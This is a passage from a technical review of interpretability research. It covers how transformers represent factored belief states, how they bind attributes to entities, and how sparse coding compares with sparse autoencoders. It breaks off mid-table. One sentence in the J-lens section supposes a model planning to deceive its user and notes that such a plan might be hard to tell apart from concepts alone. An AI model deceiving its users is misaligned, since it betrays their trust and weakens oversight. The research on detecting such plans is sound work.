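The capacity results describe what a residual stream can hold. How training fills it is hard to check with ordinary text, because nobody has a full list of the hidden variables behind the text. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small transformers on artificial sequences generated by several random processes at once. They asked whether each process would get its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, much as the theorem on image encoders requires for separate attributes.

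### Five processes in one token

Five processes run in parallel, each emitting one symbol per step, and the five symbols together determine a single token. Three of the processes have three possible symbols and two have four, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 different tokens. The transformer receives only the token's number, and nothing in the data marks it as a combination of five symbols.

The three-symbol processes, called Mess3, each have three hidden states. At each step, a process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6, and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2.

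An observer who sees only the symbols can't be certain of the hidden state, but can keep a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far. If the three states start out equally likely, the symbol 0 changes their probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A second 0 changes them to about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, while a 1 instead would give 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the belief state varies in only two dimensions and can be drawn as a point in a triangle.

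The other two processes, called Bloch Walks, simulate repeated interactions with a quantum bit. No finite set of hidden states can generate their symbols, but the information needed to predict them also varies in two dimensions.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, examined transformers trained on one hidden process at a time. For Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern inside the triangle, and a linear projection of the residual stream closely reproduced this pattern. A transformer trained on five processes could track the beliefs in more than one way.

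### One joint belief or five separate ones

Suppose two independent processes can each be in state A or B, and the first is in A with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. The joint belief assigns probability 0.54 to AA, 0.36 to AB, 0.06 to BA and 0.04 to BB. Joint beliefs like this vary in three dimensions, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. The separate beliefs need only two numbers, 0.9 and 0.6, and the four joint probabilities can be calculated from them by multiplication.

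For *N* processes with three hidden states each, a joint belief varies in 3^*N* − 1 dimensions, while separate beliefs vary in a total of 2*N*. With five processes, that is 242 dimensions for a joint belief and 10 for separate ones. The two Bloch Walks don't change this count, since each contributes a three-dimensional space to the joint description.

Separate beliefs lose no information if the processes are *conditionally independent*, which means that an observer who knows the token can update the belief about each process without considering the others. Let ηₙ be the list of probabilities for process *n*. Let Tₙ(x) be a matrix whose entries are the probabilities that the process moves from one state to another while emitting its part of token x. The update is

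new ηₙ = ηₙTₙ(x) / (sum of the entries of ηₙTₙ(x)).

If the beliefs start out independent, updates of this form keep them independent.

The processes can still influence one another. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged them in a chain, where the symbol from one process determined which rules the next one followed. The observer can read that symbol from the token, so it knows which rules applied and can still update its belief about each process separately.

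Noise in the tokens breaks this condition. Suppose two processes are each in A or B with equal probability, and each token shows both states, except that one token in five is drawn uniformly at random from the four possibilities. After the token AA, the joint belief is 0.85 for AA and 0.05 for each of the other combinations. Each process on its own is in A with probability 0.9, so multiplying the separate beliefs gives 0.81 for AA and 0.01 for BB.

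The separate beliefs leave out the link between the two processes. If later evidence shows that the first process was in B, the token must have been noise, so the second process is equally likely to have been in A or B. An observer with separate beliefs would still put the probability that the second process was in A at 0.9.

### How many dimensions the transformers used

The main experiments used a transformer with four layers, *d* = 120 and sequences of eight tokens. Shai and colleagues measured its *effective dimension*, the number of orthogonal directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in its activations. By this measure, separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions and a joint belief would need 135, which is fewer than 242 because some directions vary very little.

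Before training, the activations needed about 100 dimensions. The number fell below 10 early in training, then settled at 11. For the chain of dependent processes, it settled at 10. A residual stream with 120 entries is too small to represent the joint belief, which could have caused the low number, but transformers with *d* = 480 also used far fewer dimensions than a joint belief needs. So did transformers trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens.

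Two older kinds of network, which read a sequence one step at a time, gave similar but less clear results, so separate beliefs are not unique to transformers. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them, while one with 64 used about 16.

The form of the output layer may explain part of this. It exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. When the processes are independent, the correct score for a token is a sum of five parts, one for each symbol, and these parts vary in at most 12 dimensions. Shai and colleagues took their main measurements after the last layer, and in their data the belief about each process corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next symbol. A network that combined the processes in its middle layers and separated its predictions only at the end could therefore give the same count.

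The token embeddings make that less likely. After training, the embeddings varied in only about 12 dimensions, and different groups of dimensions sorted the tokens by their symbols for different processes. The network had therefore split each token into its five symbols before the first layer.

The effective dimension also leaves out 5% of the variance, which could contain some information about links between processes. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, notes that measures based on variance cannot count features stored in superposition. The effective dimension of 11 is good evidence against a full joint belief, but it is not a complete count of the features in the stream.

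### Testing for orthogonality

A total of about 10 dimensions doesn't show how the five subspaces lie relative to one another. To find the subspace for one process, Shai and colleagues varied its symbols while holding those of the other four fixed, then subtracted the average activation. They repeated this with many choices of the fixed symbols and looked for the directions with the most variance.

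After training, the dimensions of the five subspaces at the 95% threshold added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions. Before training, the sum was far larger than the combined dimension. Each Bloch Walk took up four dimensions, which leaves two for each Mess3 process.

Shai and colleagues treat it as a sign of orthogonality when the subspaces' dimensions add up to the dimension of their combined span, but an exact match only shows that the subspaces share no direction. They can still be far from perpendicular. The lines along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) together span two dimensions, yet their cosine is 0.6. The 95% threshold makes the test only slightly stricter, since two lines with equal variance count as two dimensions unless their cosine is at least 0.9.

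A second measurement does test orthogonality, because it uses the angles between subspaces. For two planes, the overlap is

(cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂) / 2,

where θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other, and θ₂ is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair. The overlap is 0 if the planes are orthogonal and 1 if they are identical. For the two lines above, the equivalent figure is 0.6², or 0.36.

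The overlap fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the two strongest directions of each process. Those two directions were enough to recover most of the pattern of belief states. This is evidence that the main parts of the beliefs lie in nearly orthogonal planes, with some sharing among the weaker directions. Two random planes in 120 dimensions would have an average overlap of only 2/120, or about 0.017, so low overlap after training is less informative than the drop from the strong overlap at the start.

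The directions within a plane are not orthogonal. The three states of a Mess3 process form the corners of a triangle, and in a regular triangle any two directions from the centre to the corners have a cosine of −0.5. The triangles in the toy networks saved dimensions, but this one arises because the three probabilities add up to 1. Shai and colleagues conclude that even a model with dimensions to spare would not make all its concepts orthogonal.

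### What training learns first

Shai and colleagues then made separate beliefs inaccurate by replacing a share of the tokens with random ones. They trained transformers at noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to that arrangement. With 10% or more, they gradually spread over more dimensions as the network learned the links between processes.

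Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separate parts, even when it makes predictions less accurate. The early collapse fits that interpretation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the network learns the most useful information first. The separate beliefs contain much of the information the network needs, and learning the links between them improves its predictions later. The transformers did eventually use more dimensions than separate beliefs require when this improved their predictions. With *d* = 120, they also had too few dimensions for a complete joint belief, so the final dimensions at high noise don't show how many a wider network would use.

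### Parts that interact

The experiments so far show where information about each process lies, but not whether the transformer uses it. Even untrained networks contain much of this information. In one setup, Ehrlich and colleagues fitted linear probes to an untrained transformer and recovered the belief states with an R² of at least 0.83. Training raised this to at least 0.998. An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence by itself that a network has learned to track anything.

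Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on two simulated agents, each of which received the other's output as its input. They proved that an observer's beliefs about the two agents remain separate if they start independent and the observer sees both outputs. They used activation patching to replace the transformer's belief about one agent with its belief from another sequence. This moved the transformer's prediction about 98% of the way from the original to the correct prediction for the altered belief. The transformer therefore used the subspaces that represented these beliefs, and an experimenter could change one belief without changing the other. How well the method worked varied across the processes they tried.

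In a larger experiment, each of up to five agents passed its output to the next. Separate beliefs vary in eight dimensions per agent, while a joint belief about five agents varies in 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions. The joint belief hardly varies along most of these, but capturing 95% of its variance would still take 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents. In all three cases, the transformers' effective dimension was within one of the figure for separate beliefs.

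Hiding one agent's output had the opposite effect. In an experiment with two agents, the complete data required eight dimensions, but the data with one output missing required about 22. The observer had to consider every possible hidden output, and each one implied different states for both agents. The transformers' effective dimension rose in all ten comparisons, from an average of 16 to 27.

Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint sequence of two signals can be described as the behaviour of two interacting agents, so finding such a description is not evidence that there are two agents. Such a description saves dimensions only if the agents are simple enough, and there may be several ways to divide the same data into agents. Which division a transformer would learn is an open question.

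### How far this carries to language

Ordinary words rarely reveal the state of each hidden variable separately. For example, an exclamation mark may come from an enthusiastic writer or a sarcastic one, so an observer who sees the mark and then learns that the writer is not enthusiastic should think sarcasm more likely. The mark links the observer's beliefs about the two variables, as noisy tokens also do, and a representation that kept those beliefs strictly separate would lose the link.

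*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved closer to natural language by adding one known variable to generated text. A language model wrote the text while being steered along one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the steering moved to a neighbouring one. A new transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on this text, tracked the ideal belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A probe identified the direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the probabilities of the model that wrote the text.

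Much of this result didn't depend on learning how the variable changed. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven directions, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The experiment also had only one planted variable, so it could not show whether several would occupy orthogonal subspaces.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, for groups of dictionary entries whose activity formed triangles or similar shapes. Thirteen groups were promising. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single dictionary entry, at least for some samples. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test according to the detailed results, but one did according to a caption. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. On a small transformer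 trained on a five-part process with 432 tokens, the same search found all five parts but recovered the corresponding beliefs with an average R² of only 0.61.

Representing beliefs about each part separately avoids exponential growth, but every added part still needs more dimensions, so the number of parts is a further obstacle. A residual stream with *d* = 4,096 has room to give 2,048 three-state processes a plane each, but not to give a million features an orthogonal direction each.

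In the synthetic experiments, all five processes were active at every token, and the transformers had 120 dimensions, far more than the 10 the processes needed. The experiments therefore did not test transformers with rarely active parts or too few dimensions. How often a part is active may affect whether it gets its own dimensions, as it did in the toy networks. A language model could therefore have separate subspaces for a few variables that matter at almost every token, such as the language of the text, and overlapping directions for the many features that rarely occur. Overlaps between those rarer features could also reflect correlations in the text, as they did for words in Wikipedia.

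Some dictionary entries in sparse autoencoders are active on a large share of tokens, which is unexpected if all features are rare. Shai and colleagues suggest that these entries may be pieces of belief subspaces that are always in use. To test this in a language model, researchers would need to identify the variable behind such a subspace and then change it without disturbing the others, as Ehrlich and colleagues did with their simulated agents.

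## Which colour belongs to which shape

In the experiments of Shai and colleagues, each process had its own subspace and only one state at a time. A scene with two coloured shapes is harder to represent, because both objects have a colour and a shape. Suppose that four features each have their own entry in a vector:

red = (1, 0, 0, 0), blue = (0, 1, 0, 0), square = (0, 0, 1, 0), circle = (0, 0, 0, 1).

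Let the four coordinates represent red, blue, square and circle. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1), so the two together make (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square and a red circle add up to the same vector, so the sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. This is a binding problem, as with the duck and the capybara. Interference doesn't cause it, since all four directions are orthogonal, and neither more dimensions nor a better decoder would help.

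### Binding inside a single vector

One remedy is to give every pair its own direction, such as one for "red square" and another for "blue circle". A thousand nouns that can each be the subject or the object of a thousand verbs would need two million directions. Superposition makes room for that many if few are active at once. But if the directions are unrelated, nothing the network learns about red squares carries over to red stars, which is also a weakness of Thorpe's one-neuron-per-object code.

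In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed using *tensor products* to build the vector for a pair from the vectors for its parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains the method using a fraction. The number 3 is a *filler* (a piece of content), "numerator" is a *role* (a place in a structure), and each has its own vector. Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector gives a table of numbers that stands for "3 as the numerator". Adding the tables for all the filler-role pairs gives one table for the whole fraction.

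In the scene with two shapes, we can treat the colours as fillers and the shapes as roles. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 0) and circle (0.6, 0.8). The table for a red square has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the table for a blue circle has the rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A blue square and a red circle give the same two rows in the opposite order, so the two scenes now have different sums.

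To find the colour of the square, a reader takes the dot product of each row with (1, −0.75), the vector that separated French from questions in the earlier example. This vector is orthogonal to the circle vector, and its dot product with the square vector is 1. The results are 1 and 0 for the first scene, so its square is red, and 0 and 1 for the second, so its square is blue. This step, called *unbinding*, is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

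A filler with 64 entries and a role with 64 entries produce a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, which would fill the residual stream of many models. Placing the result inside a larger structure, such as a sentence within a sentence, multiplies the size by 64 again, to 262,144. If every filler and role has only one non-zero entry, the table has one cell per pair, so it is the one-neuron-per-object code arranged in a grid. The advantage over that code comes from unbinding, which works the same way for every colour, even one that has never appeared with a square.

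Several later methods compress the table. *Circular convolution* sums the table's cells along diagonals that wrap around at the edges, so combining two vectors with *d* entries gives a result with only *d* entries. For (a₁, a₂, a₃) and (b₁, b₂, b₃), the first entry of the result is a₁b₁ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂. The compression makes unbinding approximate. With random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the error in reading a filler is typically about 0.05 for ten stored pairs and 0.16 for 100. The same number of active features in a random code would cause the same interference, so a compressed pair takes up about as much room as any other feature. However, circular convolution gives the same result in either order, so it cannot distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck unless the network also has vectors for roles such as "top" and "bottom".

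Wattenberg and Viégas describe another method, which resembles the output of an attention layer more closely. It stores an ordered pair (x, y) as

Ax + By,

where A and B are two fixed matrices. For the duck on the capybara, x is the duck and y the capybara. This method is closely related to tensor products. For any one role, building the tensor product and compressing it linearly amounts to multiplying the filler by a fixed matrix.

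The matrices do not have to put x and y in separate subspaces. If A and B are random rotations, a million features become two million nearly orthogonal directions, and interference depends mainly on how many are active. In 4,096 dimensions, two objects with 20 active features each cause typical interference of 0.10, compared with 0.07 for one such object. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the method uses superposition to achieve composition, although the two usually compete. Applying the method repeatedly gives tree structures, because the vector for a phrase can be combined with others to form the vector for a longer phrase.

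Attention layers produce sums of this kind because each attention head (one of several units working in parallel in a layer) multiplies whatever it copies by its own matrix. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) works out the result for two heads in succession. The stream at one position then contains eight terms, one for each of four tokens and one for each of their positions, and each copied term has been multiplied by the matrices of the heads that copied it. *Attention as Binding* (2025) says that real models only approximate clean binding, because their vectors are not exactly orthogonal, a single head often has several functions, and a head that attends to many tokens can blend separate pairs.

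### Identity vectors and token positions

A transformer has a residual stream at every token, so it can spread a scene across several vectors instead of fitting it all into one. In "red square and blue circle", an attention head can copy "red" to the position of "square", where there is no other shape to confuse it with. This keeps the pairs separate by using more positions instead of more dimensions, but to retrieve the square's colour at a later token, an attention head has to find the right position.

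Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models track which attribute belongs to which entity using vectors that the paper calls binding IDs. They gave a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lived in. On their account, the model adds one binding ID to the activations at "Alice" and "France" and another to those at "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer the question, it selects the country whose binding ID matches Bob's.

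Markers of this kind work only if the items stay at separate positions. In a single vector, adding marker 1 to "red" and "square" and marker 2 to "blue" and "circle" gives the same total as marking a blue square and a red circle, because a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are grouped.

To test their account, Feng and Steinhardt averaged activations over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the second marker and the first. They then added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the markers and leave the countries unchanged. Judged against the original text, the model's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the markers on the names instead had the same effect. Exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected, because the names and countries then matched again. Random vectors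 of the same length had almost no effect.

The markers also seem to be independent of the content they mark. Feng and Steinhardt took markers from a task about coloured shapes and used them in the task about countries, with three pairs in each text. The model answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% when the markers came from the countries task and about 30% with random vectors or none. Because the same markers work for any content, they need far fewer dimensions than a separate direction for every pair would. However, the model confused items whose markers were close together. Weighted sums of markers worked well if they were far enough apart.

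Feng and Steinhardt found such markers in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested, and the exchanges worked better in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a version for texts in which each person has several attributes. The models encoded the person's number and the relation's number as a position on a low-dimensional grid. Moving an attribute's activation across the grid changed which attribute the model predicted.

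### Retrieval from longer lists

Two or three pairs are an easy test. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". It considered three ways a model might find what Tim loves. The model could use the position of Tim's group, which is fourth (a *positional* mechanism), look for the group that contains the word "Tim" (a *lexical* one), or follow an already retrieved pointer to "tea" (a *reflexive* one).

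To tell these apart, they took the activation at the last token of a second prompt and patched it into the first. The second prompt reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. If the activation carries Ann's position, which is second, the model should answer "jam", because Joe and jam are second in the original list. If it carries the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

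Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of all three in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Position alone largely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but explained only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right one. This may be because the markers for neighbouring groups in the middle of a list are too similar, like those that Feng and Steinhardt moved close together.

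How much the models used each of the other two mechanisms depended on word order. A word can draw information only from itself and the words before it, so in "Tim loves tea", "tea" can carry information about "Tim" but not the reverse. The models therefore relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group and on the pointer mechanism when it came first.

A simple formula that combined the three mechanisms predicted the answers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. The combination still worked when the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, most of the positional information about the first half of the list disappeared.

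*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also found separate subspaces for order and for words in the vectors that attention heads compare. Most of these tests use short, regular texts, so they may miss mechanisms that models use to process ordinary writing. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studied how models track objects swapped between boxes, but tested only a single swap of objects with one-token names.

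### What an observer can miss

Binding through matrices would fill a dictionary with the "echo" features that Wattenberg and Viégas predict. If activations have the form x + Ay, a sparse autoencoder will probably find 2*m* directions for *m* features. Ordered triples would give three copies of each feature, and trees could give many more. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many dictionary entries onto others with the same meaning. Finding one would be strong evidence of echoes, and researchers could use the matrix to group the copies.

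Tensor products could cause even more duplication, because *m* features can form *m*² ordered pairs. As a possible example, Wattenberg and Viégas cite a dictionary with one entry for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. A dictionary may also miss some pairs because they are too rare. For example, it could learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but not "inspiring architecture".

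Wattenberg and Viégas use "dark matter" for information that a search for directions representing concepts would miss. Identity vectors might be dark matter, because they only need to differ from one another within a text and don't have to correspond to any concept. Feng and Steinhardt could find them by averaging because the second pair had a similar identity vector in every text. That vector means roughly "second pair", so a search for concepts might overlook it or fail to interpret it.

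A plan by the model to deceive the user involves the same concepts as a plan by the user to deceive the model, so a list of words might not distinguish the two. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin et al., 2026) tests for this problem with the J-lens, which translates activations into words. The J-lens assigns each word in the vocabulary the direction that, on average, most directly raises the model's score for that word. It then lists the words whose directions are most active.

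Linear probes were trained to tell whether a person in a sentence, such as a doctor or a nurse, performed or received the action. The probes read either the whole residual stream at the end of the sentence or only part of it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
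| Everything except the J-lens part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of the same size as the J-lens part | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| The J-lens part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The J-lens part held less information about roles than a random subspace of the same size, although nearly all that information was available elsewhere in the stream. But these probes were trained and tested on the same pairs of nouns. When Dawlah and colleagues tested them on a pair left out of training, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance for every source. They attribute this to the probing setup. The high scores therefore don't show that the models represent "the one who acts" in the same way for every noun.

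The J-lens directions may still matter for binding. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active ones at the noun lowered accuracy on questions about who did what from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on questions about the people's professions stayed at 92%. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding. Steering binding along such directions had no more effect than the controls, but a separate check suggested the interventions may have been too weak.

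A model may not use a binding that can be found in its activations. *Legible Failures* (2026) found that in some trials where a model answered a binding question incorrectly, a linear probe could still read the correct binding from the activations. Pushing the activation towards the probe's answer raised the estimated accuracy in all eight models given this intervention.

### Parts that a process can act on

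The question of whether neural networks can bind at all is much older than transformers. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks are inherently limited in representing complex directional relations. In a symbol system, the expression for "the duck is on the capybara" contains a separate symbol for each animal. A rule can act on whichever symbol comes first, so it still works when the animals change places. A sum of features has no separate parts for a rule to act on in this way.

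Smolensky's tensor products offer a way to represent which colour belongs to which shape, because a fixed linear operation can extract each part from the whole. A critic can object that the network may never use those parts, even if they can be extracted.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether tensor products describe real models. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs. Linearly transformed tensor products fitted the activations at the full stop in three language models with an R² above 0.60, and the whole-sentence vectors from three models designed to represent texts as vectors with an R² above 0.90. In the language models, Zhang and McCoy then used the tensor products fitted at each layer to construct the change in activation that should replace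 one subject with another. This change affected the models' answers almost exactly as ordinary activation patching did, with correlations above 0.999.

The patching test shows that a sum of word-and-role vectors can reproduce the relevant changes, but it is weaker evidence that those vectors are tensor products. The word (filler) vectors had 128 dimensions and the role vectors had four. With only 82 words and three roles, the fitted map could give every word-and-role pair an arbitrary direction, so "actor" as a subject and "actor" as an object might have nothing in common. A better test is to leave some pairs out of the fitting and see whether the fit predicts them from their parts. Zhang and McCoy report that it predicted the omitted pairs in an exploratory experiment.

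The exchanges of identity vectors address the critic's objection more directly. They changed which country belonged to which person but left the names and countries alone, and the model's answers changed to match. The model's later computation therefore acted on the binding separately from the content. Similarly, *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer learned to use its residual stream as addressable memory, with attention heads carrying the values of variables between positions. But models are less reliable than an ideal symbol system, because they can confuse neighbouring items in a list, such as the ninth and tenth.

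Whether a network learns to bind in this way depends heavily on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". Swapping the identity vectors changed the answer in 100% of trials when tokens could appear in any role during training, but in 44% when each token always had the same role. The figure was 23% with a vocabulary of five.

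Attention was not necessary, since a plain MLP also reached 100%. However, the MLP received all the tokens side by side, so it had a separate place for each one from the start.

Li and Webb also trained networks to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. When each token kept the same role throughout training, the networks answered new examples of the same kind almost perfectly, but swapping their representations of the roles had almost no effect. With a vocabulary of 100, these networks failed when tokens changed roles, though networks with larger vocabularies still succeeded. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept these results and reply that a symbol system can recombine its parts by design, whereas a network learns to do so only if simpler solutions don't work on its training data.

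## Recovering features that appear in new combinations

Like the networks they analyse, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn from examples, so they too may fail when familiar features appear together for the first time. An SAE also has to learn its own dictionary, and an entry may represent a combination such as "red square" instead of "red" or "square" alone.

### One pass or many steps

An SAE reads an activation x in a single pass. Its encoder computes

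h = ReLU(W(x − c) + b),

where each row of W is the probe vector for one dictionary entry, and b and c are learned constants. The list h has one value per entry, and most of the values are zero. To keep h sparse, some SAEs add a penalty on the sum of its values during training. A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero.

Sparse coding, an older method, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches afresh for the list h that minimises

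½|x − Dh|² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …),

where Dh, as in an SAE, is the sum of the dictionary's directions, each scaled by its value in h, and λ sets the strength of the preference for sparse lists. FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) does this in small steps. Each step adjusts all the values together to reduce the error, then moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and stops it there if it would cross zero. FISTA also carries some momentum from one step to the next, which makes it faster. Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the typical number of steps at 100 to 300.

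In the earlier example of French and questions, the directions were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the true values were 2 and 1, and the activation was (2.6, 0.8). Projecting the activation onto each direction gives 2.6 and 2.2. A simple version of the algorithm, without momentum and with a negligible λ, reaches 1.63 and 1.38 after one step and 1.97 and 1.03 after ten, because each step accounts for how much of the activation the other feature already explains. With λ = 0.1, the penalty makes the estimates settle slightly too low, at 1.94 and 0.94.

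An SAE could learn probe vectors that separate these two features exactly. But in superposition some interference always remains, so training favours probes that work well on the combinations in the training data.

### A probe that is perfect in training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes and SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. In their smallest example, three features share two dimensions, and two of the features are active at a time. The training data pair the first feature with the second and the second with the third. The test data contain only the missing pair, the first with the third.

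The earlier directions for red, green and blue, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, show how a probe can fail this test. Suppose the training data contain mixtures of red with green and of green with blue, with amounts between 0 and 1. The probe has to detect whether a mixture contains more than 0.5 of red. The probe vector (1, 0.58) with a threshold of 0.5 is always right on these mixtures. Its reading equals the amount of red in a mixture of red and green, and the negative of the amount of blue in a mixture of green and blue.

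In a mixture of red and blue, however, the reading is the amount of red minus the amount of blue. With 0.9 of red and 0.6 of blue, the reading is 0.3, so the probe misses the red. If all amounts are equally likely, the probe misses 75% of the mixtures that contain more than 0.5 of red. Training on the missing pair would not fully solve the problem, because no linear probe is right for all three pairs.

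Sparse coding with the three correct directions solves it, as long as the values cannot be negative. The list of values that rebuilds the activation with the smallest total is then 0.9 of red and 0.6 of blue. If negative values were allowed, 0.3 of red and −0.6 of green would rebuild it with a smaller total.

### Wrong directions in the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then repeated the test with 50 to 10,000 features, ten of them active at a time. The first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. For each method, a classifier used the recovered values to predict whether the first feature was above 0.5.

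FISTA with the true directions, which the paper calls the oracle, was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so the activations contained enough information to recover the features. DL-FISTA, a version that also had to learn the directions, alternated between finding the values and adjusting the dictionary. With up to 500 features, it was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for a linear probe.

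To find out why SAEs did worse, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. They then matched dictionary entries to features and measured the average correlation between recovered and true values. It stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4, while DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 when the number of features was not too large. The SAEs' dictionary vectors had about the right length but pointed in the wrong directions. These results are the main evidence for the paper's conclusion that the dictionary, not the encoder, causes most of the failure.

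The encoders also made mistakes. With 5,000 features, ten of them active, an SAE with a ReLU activated about 120 entries, of which typically only one was correct. With 100 features, a TopK SAE learned nearly the right directions (average cosine 0.93), but only about half the features it activated were actually active, so the encoder seems to have been the weaker part.

DL-FISTA also failed with many features. Its correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features, perhaps partly because it had too little data. These comparisons used 5,000 training examples, so each of the 10,000 features was active only about five times. With 100 features, DL-FISTA needed about 1,000 examples, or about 100 appearances per feature, to reach a correlation of 0.98. The ReLU and TopK SAEs, however, levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 with 100 features, even when the number of examples rose to 100,000.

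The test also put linear methods at a disadvantage because its activations had only 47 dimensions for 100 features. That is close to the minimum for sparse recovery and too few for a linear method to read the features reliably. It is unknown whether language models pack their features this tightly.

### Results on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows the true features in a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text classification tasks, such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography. They applied each method to activations from two small models and trained a classifier on the output.

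| What the classifier read | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE values | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA values | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The differences for Pythia are too small to mean much, and its SAE was trained on only 50,000 tokens. On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. Its dictionary had 16,384 entries, so sparse coding is practical at that size.

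None of these tasks tested new combinations, because the training and test texts were of the same kind. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts. The failure on new combinations is therefore well established for artificial data but not for language models.

### Encoders that take several steps

Some SAEs combine a learned dictionary with an encoder that takes several steps. A matching-pursuit SAE subtracts one entry at a time, starting with the largest reading. It sets each entry's value when it selects the entry and, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, does not revise it later. In the example of French and questions, it would assign 2.6 to French, which is too high, and 0.64 to the question, which is too low.

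Vompa proposes another design, IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding. It starts with a TopK SAE's estimate and computes the part of the activation that the estimate misses. It then adjusts all the feature values together and again keeps only the largest. The number of steps does not depend on how many features are active, whereas matching pursuit needs at least one step per feature.

Vompa trained both kinds on activations from the image encoder CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B. The table shows how well the SAEs rebuilt CLIP's activations and how much each model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose when the model ran on the rebuilt activations.

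| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: rise in loss | Qwen3-4B: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
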